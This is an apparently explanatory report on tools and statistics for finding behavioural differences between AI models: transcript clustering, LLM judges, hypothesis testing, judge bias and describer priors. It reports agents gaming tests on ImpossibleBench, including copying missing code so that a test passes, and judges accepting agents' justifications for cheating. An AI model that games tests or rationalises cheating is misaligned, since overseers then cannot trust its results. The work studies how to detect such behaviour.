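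*Hodoscope Visualization for Efficient Human Supervision* (2026), a blog post about the tool, gives another reason for leaving the verdict to people. The researchers had found that judges often accepted an agent's sophisticated justification for cheating, possibly because agents and judges receive similar training.

Once a person has found a new kind of cheating, they can use a judge to look for more of it. The researchers picked six examples from Hodoscope's clusters on ImpossibleBench and added them to a judge's instructions, which already prohibited changing tests. Each judge then scored whole transcripts for signs of cheating. The table gives the AUC (the chance that a judge scores a random transcript with cheating above a random honest one) and the share of cheating transcripts caught when the judge wrongly flags 5% of honest ones.

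| Judge | AUC without examples | AUC with examples | Caught without examples | Caught with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with high reasoning effort | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped the two older judges but made the best one much worse. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the best judge already recognized such cheating, and that the examples may have distracted it from other kinds. Switching to a newer judge helped far more than adding examples to an older one. However, the experiment used a kind of cheating that the instructions already described in general terms. Examples might be more useful for behavior the judge doesn't recognize, like the lookup that Opus called routine, but the researchers didn't test this.

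### What a comparison of actions misses

Hodoscope needs at least two groups that differ meaningfully, and like other comparisons, it misses faults the groups share. Ordinary clustering can sometimes reveal such a fault. Dar describes a cluster of steps in which a search had found nothing. A broken tool was returning "no matches" for searches that should have succeeded. The agents tried other approaches and often finished their tasks, so their success rates didn't reveal the problem. Comparing two agents with the same broken tool might not have revealed it either. This is one of five cases Dar reports from users of the company's own system. Dar doesn't say how many faults the clusters missed.

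Single events are as hard to find with Hodoscope as with Clio, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that finding them would probably require extra assumptions or a targeted search.

Two agents can also take the same actions and draw different conclusions. Dar found that pairs of models investigated a warning almost as similarly when they disagreed about it as when they agreed. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order, but only one reported a vulnerability. A map of their searches and file reads would show no difference, although one gave the wrong answer.

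Sometimes the evidence is spread over several transcripts that each look harmless. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, give the example of someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. Their system, Meerkat, clusters the transcripts and has an agent search the clusters for sets that are harmful together. However, the user has to state beforehand what kind of violation Meerkat should look for.

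### Tools that start from a question

Inspect Scout, which the UK's AI Security Institute built with Meridian Labs, also starts from something the user wants to know. Its basic unit, a scanner, is a function that extracts one kind of result from a transcript. The simplest scanner Meridian Labs describes is a prompt with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent appears to solve the task in a way the user didn't intend. Ready-made scanners check for refusals, attempts to use unavailable tools, and signs of evaluation awareness.

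The procedure in UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* leaves some room for unexpected findings. The analyst begins with a broad question, then reads some transcripts and may have a language model look for patterns before settling on precise signals. They choose which scanners to write based on what they notice at this stage. Hodoscope could help by suggesting which actions to read first.

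Docent, Transluce's tool for examining agent transcripts, originally worked in a similar way. The user described a behavior, a language model searched for it, and the program clustered the matches. Transluce's *Search and clustering* no longer recommends this as the main way to use the tool. In the newer version, a coding agent writes a short program that selects transcripts, has a language model answer a question about each one, and groups the answers. In one example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the program has a language model summarize any mistakes in each of 100 transcripts, then sorts the summaries into 5 to 10 categories.

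Transluce now also offers an agent that can "surface new behaviors" in response to a broad request, so the contrast with Hodoscope is one of degree. But even a broad question can exclude the important action. For example, a model asked about mistakes might not report that MiniMax-M2.5 copied the missing code, because the copied code worked and the agent passed the test.

Docent can also compare two models on the same tasks by having a language model read a failed run alongside successful ones. Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts will probably name a difference even if there isn't a real one, so such comparisons can suggest hypotheses but not confirm them. To find out whether one agent spends less time exploring files, for example, Transluce recommends having the model estimate that time for each transcript separately and then comparing the estimates.

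## Testing whether a described difference is real

Some of the differences a describer reports between two sets of replies will be false, as Transluce warns. A few of these will pass a statistical test by chance, and good methods can limit how many do. But a false difference can also appear because the judge makes more mistakes on one model's replies than on the other's, and a larger sample only makes that difference look more certain.

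### How false claims pass

Suppose a describer proposes 200 hypotheses about two versions of an assistant, and 20 of them are true. The developer tests each one on new replies and accepts it if its p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the versions did not differ, so a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing. Suppose also that a true hypothesis has an 80% chance of passing, which is called the power of the test.

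| | Hypotheses | Chance of passing | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| False | 180 | 5% | 9 |

Suppose 20 of 200 proposed hypotheses are true, and a test accepts 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. On average, it will accept 16 true hypotheses and 9 false ones, so 36% of the findings will be wrong. The test's threshold limits how many false hypotheses pass, but the share of wrong findings also depends on how many proposals are true. If 100 of the 200 were true, the same test would accept 80 true hypotheses and 5 false ones on average, and only 6% of the findings would be wrong.

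Comparing more models increases the number of tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that four models form six pairs. A developer who tested 200 hypotheses on each pair would run 1,200 tests.

### Why the same replies can't propose and test

Suppose 20 properties differ between two sets of replies only by chance, and the describer reports the one that differs most. If the developer tests that property on the same replies at the 5% significance level, it passes whenever any of the 20 would have passed. If the properties are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. On new replies, the reported property has a 5% chance of passing.

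Correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve this problem, because nobody knows how many properties the describer considered before choosing one. On held-out replies, only the hypotheses it wrote down count as tests, because it didn't use those replies to choose them.

The replies also have to be split by prompt, as Pope and colleagues do. Suppose the developer collects 50 replies from each version to a question about Porto, and the newer version nearly always recommends port wine. If a program divides the replies at random, about 25 from each version land in each half, and the hypothesis "recommends alcohol more often" passes easily on the held-out half even if it is true of only that question. If all the replies about Porto stay in one half, the hypothesis has to hold for other questions. This matters most when a prompt bank is small. One of the banks Pope and colleagues used had only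 817 questions, so they sampled 20 to 100 replies to each.

Repeated replies also make a test look stronger than it is. If there are m replies to each prompt, and replies to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, then N replies carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 200 replies, 10 per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 36. A test that treats all 200 as independent will return p-values that are far too small. The usual remedy is to average the replies to each prompt, or to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts.

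### Correcting for many tests

The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. It limits the chance of accepting even one false hypothesis. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. It sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with

(i / M) × 5%

It then finds the last position where the p-value is within its limit, and accepts that hypothesis and all those before it. Here are five p-values:

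| Position | p-value | Limit without correction | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Without a correction, the developer accepts four hypotheses. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts three and Bonferroni accepts one.

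Both corrections also reject some true hypotheses. The table below covers the same 200 hypotheses, assuming that the 20 true differences are equally large and that the test statistic follows a bell curve.

| Correction | True hypotheses accepted | False hypotheses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 9 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | about 7 | about 0.3 |
| Bonferroni | about 3 | about 0.05 |

Benjamini–Hochberg removes nearly all the false findings, but it also removes more than half of the true ones. The developer can recover the true findings by having the judge read more replies for each hypothesis. Proposing fewer, better hypotheses would also help, because each additional false hypothesis makes the significance thresholds stricter for the others.

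The 5% is an average over many uses of the procedure, so any single list may contain a larger share of false claims. It also covers only mistakes due to chance.

### The judge as a measuring instrument

A judge has two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of replies with a property that it recognizes, and its specificity is the share of replies without the property that it correctly clears. If the true rate is p, the judge reports

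measured rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose 5% of each version's replies flatter the user. The judge correctly labels 90% of the flattering replies from either version, but it also labels some merely enthusiastic replies as flattery, and the newer version is more enthusiastic.

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
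| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Flattery correctly reported | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| False alarms | 4.75% | 14.25% |
| Measured rate | 9.25% | 18.75% |

The judge's mistakes make flattery appear to have doubled when it hasn't changed. Collecting more replies doesn't reveal the error, since the difference of 9.5 percentage points is about six times its standard error with 1,000 replies from each version and about 20 times with 10,000. Held-out data doesn't help either, because the judge makes the same mistakes there, and no correction for multiple tests would make a result this strong non-significant.

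The errors cause this problem only because their rates differ between the versions. If the specificity were 0.95 for both, the measured rates would be equal. A real increase from 5% to 25% would be measured as an increase from 9.25% to 26.25%, which is slightly too small but in the right direction. So a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a comparison is sound.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives a real example that compares prompts instead of models. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. A follow-up message then either asked the model to reconsider or expressed confidence in its knowledge, and an automatic scorer checked whether the model made up facts. The scorer did well overall, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6%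 for one kind of message to 33.3% for another.

Expressing confidence raised the rate of made-up facts by 9.3 percentage points on 300 matched cases, as measured by the scorer. The increase was 2.3 points when a separate language model rated the cases using a written rubric, and the margin of error included zero. A third model's ratings also gave an increase of 2.3 points. No humans rated the cases, so the true figure is unknown. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain because they come from only 20 to 40 replies per message. A test could not rule out that these rates were all equal.

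### Four remedies and their limits

Blinding means hiding from the judge which model wrote a reply, so that it can't favor a model by name. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a blinded judge to check whether titles recommended by four models were in a catalog. The judge came from the same company as one of the models, but its net error was nearly the same for that model (−4.1 percentage points) as for the other three (−3.9). Blinding would not have helped with the enthusiastic replies, because the judge in that case reacted to their style.

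Human labels make it possible to measure the judge's errors. People label a sample of replies, and the developer uses the labels to estimate the sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both describe a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which solves the equation above for the true rate:

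p = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 5% for the older version and (0.1875 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 5% for the newer one, which removes the false difference.

The labels have to come from both versions. If the developer labels only the older version's replies and applies their error rates to both versions, the newer version's estimated rate is (0.1875 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 16.2%, and the false difference grows from 9.5 points to 11.2. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that shared labels magnify such a mismatch more when the judge is worse, because the correction divides by a smaller number. In a test on biology questions, that number was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, and a comparison with shared labels favored the wrong model with apparent confidence.

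Correcting for a judge's errors also takes many labels. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs of review comments that people had labeled as different. That is a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, but with so few pairs the true rate could be from about 1% to 9%. This uncertainty is larger than the rate of a behavior that occurs in 5% of replies. In the catalog study, one correction relied on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Crayton corrected a difference of 11.3 points using 48 labeled replies per message and got 3.2 points, with a range from −14.6 to 19.7.

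People who label replies should not see the judge's verdict first. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict on its labeling form and acknowledges that this biases the labels toward agreeing with the judge.

A second language-model judge is cheaper than human labels and can reveal that a result depends on which judge is used. Crayton's two language-model raters agreed on 94 of 96 replies in one sample, but in the matched cases, one difference was 7.0 points with one rater and 10.7 with the other. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two judges with similar training may both misclassify enthusiasm as flattery.

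When a property has a fixed form, a program can count it directly, applying the same rule to both versions. Kempf and colleagues counted tables this way, and OpenAI counted mentions of goblins. Flattery has no fixed form, so no such rule exists for it.

### How Pope and colleagues test a hypothesis

The pipeline that Pope and colleagues published in May 2026 combines several of these safeguards. Its purpose is to find side effects of an intervention, such as further training or a direct edit to a model's weights. It works as follows:

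1. The program sorts a prompt bank into groups of related prompts, called contexts, and both models answer the same prompts.
2. In each context, GPT-5 reads 20 replies from each model and writes one hypothesis of up to about 100 words, with instructions to focus on content more than style.
3. A cheaper model, the discriminator, receives the hypothesis and one held-out prompt with a reply. It does not know which model wrote the reply, and scores from 0 to 100 how well it fits the description of the first model.
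4. The program computes the AUC of these scores and tests whether it exceeds 0.5.
5. It applies Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% to all the hypotheses from one prompt bank.

The program also computes the AUC on replies from other contexts to measure how widely a difference applies. GPT-5 then summarizes the accepted hypotheses as themes. The whole procedure cost about nine cents per hypothesis.

This test has an advantage over counting flattery because there is no doubt about which model wrote each reply. A discriminator whose scores are random gets an AUC of about 0.5, so a poor discriminator will usually miss real differences rather than indicate false ones.

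The prompts came from three collections. Persona has 135 categories of statements about traits and opinions, such as agreeableness or a wish for power. The models had to say whether they would make each statement. BOLD contains the openings of Wikipedia sentences for the models to complete, and TruthfulQA has questions that people often answer wrongly because of a misconception. The program divided BOLD into 50 contexts and TruthfulQA into 15.

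### Thirty-six planted personas

In the first experiment, both models were the same version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but one had an extra instruction to answer like one of 36 personas, which included a Hindu, a narcissist, and someone interested in music. Each persona had its own category of prompts. For each persona, Pope and colleagues looked only at the 35 categories that belonged to the others, so the prompts did not ask about the trait that the instruction added.

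Nearly every context (34.6 of 35 on average) produced an accepted hypothesis, with an average AUC of 0.94. A judge decided the hypothesis described the planted persona in 65% of the contexts, and in every run at least one context revealed the persona. For example, given a statement about same-sex attraction, the plain model cited science and said it was an AI, while the Hindu persona brought up the Vedas and dharma.

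The 65% is approximate, since two of the researchers agreed on only 77% of a sample of 60 hypotheses. The judge agreed with them about as often. Success varied a lot between personas. In 88% of contexts, the pipeline recognized the persona of someone who wants to influence the world. It recognized the persona of an opponent of LGBTQ rights in only 10%, probably because Gemini tended to avoid playing that role.

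This is an easy test because an instruction to play a character changes almost every reply, and the researchers picked personas that show up readily in open-ended text. The results show that the pipeline can identify a strong difference when the prompts are unrelated to it, but real interventions tend to have much subtler effects.

### Three altered models

Pope and colleagues then compared three models with altered versions of themselves. The table shows the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs, with their average AUC in brackets.

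| Intervention | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) | Judgments per hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) | 120 |
| Knowledge editing | 41.0 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) | 200 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10.0 (0.59) | 0.67 (0.58) | 400 |

The counts rank the interventions only roughly, because some tests used more judgments and could detect smaller differences. The counts can also include one broad change in behavior dozens of times, because each context gets its own hypothesis. The average AUCs are probably a little too high, since a hypothesis had to score well on the same replies to be included.

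**Reasoning distillation.** The altered model was a Llama 3.1 8B trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. As expected, it analyzed prompts step by step. Less expectedly, it also rejected harm and deception more consistently and accepted human oversight more readily. Pope and colleagues suggest that it acquired these tendencies from DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained extensively on human feedback.

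A conventional test would have missed some of these differences. On statements about narcissism, the probability that the model agreed changed by only 0.04. But the discriminator distinguished the two models' replies with an AUC of 0.90, because the altered model responded by analyzing what the words in the statements mean.

The researchers used ROME, a knowledge-editing method, to change ten facts in a Llama 3 8B model. One edit changed Abel Seyler's last residence to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Others concerned Tajikistan and the Kh-58, a Soviet missile. The edited model often mentioned Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in response to unrelated prompts. It also described film and television actors as political exiles, prisoners or assassination victims.

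Nobody had planned the drift to Albania, and it would be hard to write a test for it beforehand. The average score on a standard check of unrelated facts was 0.80 out of 1, which was some warning of a problem, but the score doesn't show what the errors are about. The link to the edited facts is plausible, but Pope and colleagues did not test it, which they could have done by, for instance, leaving out the edit about Tirana. They also report that the edited model was more willing to justify harm. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the drift to Albania, because several of the hypotheses behind it have AUCs below 0.6.

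**Unlearning.** The third model was a Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 hypotheses from the Persona prompts passed, but about ten from BOLD did. The altered model more often left a sentence unfinished or filled it with something vague or wrong. None of the hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter.

None of the 135 hypotheses passed, which is reassuring because this was the most sensitive of the three tests. Their average AUC was 0.50, the same as guessing. The models may still respond differently to these prompts, since a single real difference would have needed an AUC of about 0.60 to pass on its own.

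The choice of discriminator also affects the counts. Pope and colleagues repeated the experiments with two others, and averaged the number of accepted hypotheses over the three prompt banks:

| Discriminator | Reasoning distillation | Knowledge editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 52.7 | 29.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 53.3 | 14.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 44.7 | 16.7 | 0.7 |

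All three models ranked the interventions in the same order, but for knowledge editing, Qwen accepted twice as many hypotheses as Gemini. Qwen also had the highest average AUC for knowledge editing, so the other two probably missed real differences. A developer who used only Gemini might have concluded that the edits did much less damage.

### A control without a difference

Pope and colleagues didn't compare a model with itself. The comparison that gave 0 out of 135 is close to that, but its two models do differ, so the result can't be used as a count of false alarms.

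*Measured or Real?* (2026) shows how to build such a control from existing data by randomly reassigning scores among the models on each test question. This makes the models equal on average, so any difference that still passes the test is false. In 200 reassignments on each of four benchmarks, between 5% and 7% produced at least one false difference, about the rate expected with a 5% threshold.

A developer could do the same with replies by randomly swapping the two versions' replies to each prompt and rerunning the whole procedure, including the describer. At nine cents per hypothesis, a run with 135 hypotheses would cost about $12. If many hypotheses passed, the developer would know something was wrong with the split or the test. But this control can't detect a judge that errs more on one version's replies, because the swapping spreads those replies evenly over both sides.

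### When a true hypothesis contains a false clause

A hypothesis can pass even if part of it is false. For example, "The newer version opens with compliments more often and gives less accurate advice" can pass even if the advice is just as accurate as before, because the discriminator can recognize the newer version's replies by their compliments. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that a passing hypothesis is useful for telling the models apart but may contain incorrect clauses. Their method encourages long hypotheses, because each additional clue can help the discriminator.

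One hypothesis about the unlearned model combines several claims about musicians with a claim that the model produced an offensive quotation full of threats. The hypothesis passed the statistical test with an AUC of 0.57. The summary then lists "Offensive or threatening content appears" as a theme, with this hypothesis as its only support. But the test never checked the claim about the quotation separately, and that claim may rest on a single reply. The pipeline doesn't test themes, although most readers will look at them.

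A hypothesis that makes several claims can be divided so that each claim is tested separately, but this means correcting for more tests. Pope and colleagues did something similar when they shortened some hypotheses by hand and scored them again. The AUC of the hypothesis about narcissism fell from 0.90 to 0.75, so the details they removed had helped to identify the model.

Even a single claim can pass for the wrong reason. If a discriminator rates longer replies as more enthusiastic, and the newer version writes longer replies, then "is more enthusiastic" will pass whether or not it is true. Something similar may have affected the distillation results. The program was supposed to remove the altered model's reasoning before the comparison, but some hypotheses mention the marker that ends it, so part of the difference may come from leftover reasoning.

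### Length and other confounders

A confounder is a third property that can account for a difference. Suppose the newer version writes more long replies, and long replies are more likely to contain a table:

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Short replies | 80 | 20 |
| Short replies with a table | 4 (5%) | 1 (5%) |
| Long replies | 20 | 80 |
| Long replies with a table | 6 (30%) | 24 (30%) |
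| All replies with a table | 10% | 25% |

The description "offers a table more often" is true, and users will notice the difference. But the difference disappears among replies of similar length, so a developer who wants fewer tables should probably start by changing the length of the replies. The developer should adjust for length to learn what changed in the model, but not to learn what users see.

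*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* adds such adjustments to HypotheSAEs for covariates, which are properties that the researcher names. One method groups the texts by covariate and subtracts each group's average from both the features and the outcome. This leaves only differences within groups, so nothing would remain in the example with tables. The method also gives small groups more weight.

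The first method fails if a difference changes direction between groups, as with the version that gave longer answers about programming and shorter ones about travel. A second method therefore allows a feature's effect to differ between groups.

The researchers tested both methods on summaries of US congressional bills with planted differences. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the descriptions matched those differences.

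| Method | Differences in rare topics | Differences that reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selection | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Adjusting within groups, with weights | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Separate effects for each group | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Each method works on the problem it was made for and does no better than ordinary selection on the other, so the researcher needs to know roughly which problem the data have. Giving GPT-4.1 the covariates and asking it directly for differences worked much worse, with scores of 0.06 and 0.22. On real speeches and classroom transcripts, experts rated the adjusted method's distinctive hypotheses slightly more helpful (3.1 against 2.5 out of 5), but they rated only five from each method.

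The paper did not test length, which would first have to be divided into ranges. These methods also cannot adjust for a covariate that nobody thought of, which is a limitation when the aim is to find something unexpected. With a language model, a developer can at least run an experiment that asks both versions to answer in under 50 words and counts the tables again.

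## Whether the categories are new or come from the describing model

A describing model may report a difference that is real and passes every statistical test, but that it would have reported without seeing any replies. Language models are trained on a lot of writing about chatbots, so they already associate chatbots with flattery and too many headings. When a describing model reports that a new version "flatters the user", the developer can test whether the claim is true, but that test doesn't show whether the description came from the replies or from the describing model's training.

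### Four meanings of "new"

People who disagree about whether these methods discover anything may have different kinds of novelty in mind.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| A concept that nobody had named | The habit of OpenAI's models for which someone had to coin the term "calculator hacking" |
| A familiar concept that nobody had linked to this model | Goblins in the metaphors of OpenAI's models |
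| A category that the investigator did not expect | The attacks on the other party's stances that LLooM revealed to a researcher who knew the posts well |
| A category that the describer would not have listed without the data | Tulu 3's tendency to write "I hope it is correct" when a problem has a character in it |

Few concepts lack a name, and the describing model can usually express those that do by combining ordinary words. The "unknown" concepts that Peng and colleagues want to find can be familiar ones that the researcher hadn't linked to the question.

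A finding can be new in one of these ways but not another. Nobody had documented that the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, but almost any describer would list "uses more tables" as a possible change without seeing any data. A describer would be unlikely to list stray mentions of Albania that way, but a developer who had just edited a fact about Tirana might watch for them.

### The skeptical argument

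A skeptic can argue that the describer's prior limits what these methods find:

1. A describer proposes the categories that its training makes likely.
2. Checking the proposals can remove a category but cannot add one.
3. So these methods will never find a category that the describer would never propose.

The argument uses the word "likely" ambiguously. Its premise is plausible if "likely" means likely given the replies in the prompt. But its conclusion is worrying only if it covers every category that the describer would not propose without seeing any replies, and some of those categories may become likely once the describer sees them.

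Some arithmetic shows how different they can be. Let p be the chance that one request to the describer produces a certain category. Over n independent requests, the chance of getting it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the chance p that a single request produces the category is 1% without data and 20% when the prompt contains replies that show the behavior. Thirty requests then produce the category at least once 26% of the time without data and 99.9% of the time with it. The skeptic is right about a behavior only if p stays near zero even when the behavior is in the prompt. That can happen if the behavior looks normal to the model, as when Claude Opus 4.6 described looking up a later fix as routine.

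Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, tested whether data change what a model proposes. They used two tables that record the performance of every neural network in a large set of designs. Language models had to claim that a certain change to a network helps more under one condition than under another, and the researchers could check each claim exactly. A panel of other language models, which saw no results, had estimated how likely each possible claim was. The score for a set of claims was

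R = Σ (T − π)

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the panel's estimate after a correction for its systematic errors. Suppose the panel gives three claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and they turn out true, false and true. Then R is 0.1 − 0.6 + 0.8, or 0.3. Someone who lists only obvious truths gets a score near zero.

On both tables, a GPT model scored higher after reading the results of 100 small experiments than after reading them in shuffled order or with the values withheld, so it was using the data and not only its prior. But on one table, it did as well when asked once for 40 claims without seeing any results. On the other, the share of its claims that were true fell from 69% to 50% when it read the results. The experiment shows that data can change a model's proposals, but claims about network designs are very different from descriptions of a chatbot's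 manner, so it doesn't show how much data changes those descriptions.

A single check can reject a proposed category, such as "flatters the user", but it doesn't supply a replacement. When checks are repeated in a loop, the failures determine what the describer reads next. VibeCheck has GPT-4o reread the pairs that the current axes get wrong, and LLooM returns to texts that no concept covers. The describer still writes every proposal, but from cases that its earlier proposals did not explain.

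### Finding the place before the words

Researchers can use clusters, sparse autoencoder features or density maps to choose which outputs to examine before anyone has described how those outputs differ. This weakens the skeptical argument, which also assumes that a language model makes that choice.

Suppose 1% of the newer version's replies mention goblins. A describer that reads 20 random replies has a 1.7% chance of seeing two or more that do. If a program first picks out a cluster, or the replies that activate some feature, and half of these mention goblins, a describer that reads 20 of them is almost certain to see several. It will then very likely list goblins, which it might never have done without the program's selection.

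Peng and colleagues similarly contrast SAEs, which learn their features from data, with another kind of network, for which experts or a language model must list the concepts before training.

Where the describer looks depends on earlier choices. An SAE can't point the describer to a feature it never learned, and an embedding may scatter a behavior over many clusters. In Clio and Hodoscope, a language model summarizes each conversation or action before the program maps them. If the summarizer's prior leads it to leave out the goblins as unimportant, the describer never sees them. Word counts and activation differences avoid this problem because they don't require a model to decide beforehand what is worth mentioning.

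### Invented, flattened and overlooked categories

The describing model's prior can cause it to invent a category that the data don't support, describe a specific behavior too generally, or miss the behavior altogether. Testing the descriptions on new texts works well for detecting invented categories but poorly for detecting the other two errors.

Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, found both invention and flattening. They had 120 people answer questions about a collection of texts using LDA, TopicGPT, LLooM or their own tool, BASS. In BASS, a language model suggests three labels for a text, and the user accepts one or writes a different one. One collection was the set of congressional bills already used to test TopicGPT and LLooM. The other was 2,000 science fiction story summaries that a language model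 had written from 16 preset themes.

They also asked GPT-4 what topics each collection was likely to contain, without showing it any texts.

| | Bills | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Topics GPT-4 named without the texts | Nearly all matched the known ones | At most two matched |
| Topics TopicGPT produced from the texts | 73 | 4 |
| TopicGPT's match with the known topics | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| LDA's match with the known topics | 0.47 | 0.56 |
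| Share of BASS's suggestions that users accepted | 93% | 62% |

The match is measured by normalized mutual information, which is 1 when two groupings agree perfectly. TopicGPT did almost as well as LDA on the bills, whose topics GPT-4 could have guessed, but far worse on the stories, whose topics GPT-4 couldn't have guessed.

For the stories, TopicGPT produced the topic "Science and Technology" with three subtopics: non-human intelligence, communication between species, and ethics. These are accurate, but the main topic is an example of flattening because it tells the reader very little about the stories. It would still pass the usual test, which checks topics against new stories, because a judge would agree that nearly every story involves science and technology.

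By contrast, TopicGPT proposed a topic about agriculture for transcripts of math lessons. Li and colleagues link this error to TopicGPT's fixed prompt templates. The error is easy to catch because a judge that checks other lessons for agriculture will find almost none.

These results also weaken earlier evidence from the bills. Lam and colleagues treated the bills as a fairer test than Wikipedia because their labels were less likely to be in the training data. But a model can guess that Congress deals with health care and taxes without having memorized the labels, so a good score on the bills can't show that a system learned its topics from the texts.

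The stories are an imperfect test because a language model wrote them all about contact with a non-human intelligence, so they are more alike than the texts in most real collections. Flattening also isn't inevitable when a language model names the categories, since LLooM produced 269 topics from the same stories. But its topics matched the known themes with a score of only 0.19, so having many categories didn't help much either.

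When a developer compares two models, flattening can hide a real difference. Suppose 2% of the newer version's replies mention goblins and none of the older version's do. Another 10% of each version's replies contain some other playful metaphor. If the describing model labels the goblin replies "uses playful metaphors", that label fits 12% of the newer version's replies and 10% of the older version's.

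| Hypothesis | Older version | Newer version | Difference in standard errors, with 1,000 replies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions goblins | 0% | 2% | 4.5 |
| Uses playful metaphors | 10% | 12% | 1.4 |

Both descriptions are true, and the difference is 2 percentage points for both. But the broad description would fail an ordinary significance test, because both versions use playful metaphors, which adds noise. The check would then discard the only evidence of the goblins. A describing model that produces a narrow range of descriptions can also pick a property that only occurs alongside the real one, as the 2022 control limited to its training hypotheses often did.

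If the describer misses a behavior, no hypothesis about it is tested, and the list of accepted hypotheses looks the same as it would if the behavior were absent.

### Asking for the categories without the data

A developer can measure the describing model's prior by repeatedly giving the model the usual instructions without any replies and recording how often each category comes up. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society*, where they asked why reviewers give some scientific papers higher scores than others.

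The study collected 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences and paired papers from the same conference whose scores were far apart. A language model, o3-mini, read summaries of 50 pairs and wrote five hypotheses about why the weaker paper had scored lower. A judge then decided for each of 5,000 pairs whether the higher-scoring paper was better in the way each hypothesis described. The next round started from 50 pairs that none of the hypotheses explained, and o3-mini had to write five hypotheses that differed from the earlier ones, which led to a total of 20 hypotheses after four rounds.

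For the baseline, o3-mini wrote 250 lists of 20 hypotheses without seeing any papers. GPT-4o then looked for each of the 20 data-based hypotheses in these lists, and also recorded how often reviewers' written comments mentioned the same point. These are six of the 20:

| Why a paper scored lower | Lists without data that include it | Pairs it explained | Reviewers' comments that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
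| Lacks theoretical rigor | 92% | 18% | 57% |
| Tests robustness too little | 84% | 28% | 53% |
| Explores failures poorly | 58% | 60% | 24% |
| Does not make its place in the literature clear | 30% | 65% | 50% |
| Connects poorly with neighboring fields | 6% | 77% | 1% |
| Requires a lot of background knowledge | 2% | 59% | 7% |

The data changed what o3-mini proposed. The five hypotheses from the first round appeared in 51% of the data-free lists on average and explained 13% of the pairs. Those from the fourth round appeared in 27% of the lists and explained 63% of the pairs. The instructions to o3-mini not to repeat itself would have caused some of the drop from 51% to 27% even without the data, but they don't account for the increase in pairs explained.

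All 20 hypotheses appeared at least once in the data-free lists, so one could argue that the papers changed the ranking of the categories without adding any. However, how often a category appears is more informative than whether it ever does, because almost any familiar idea turns up in enough lists. A category with a 1% chance of appearing in one list has a 92% chance of appearing in at least one of 250. The lowest frequencies are also rough. All 20 published shares are multiples of 2%, as they would be if they came from 50 lists, so a share of 2% may represent a single list.

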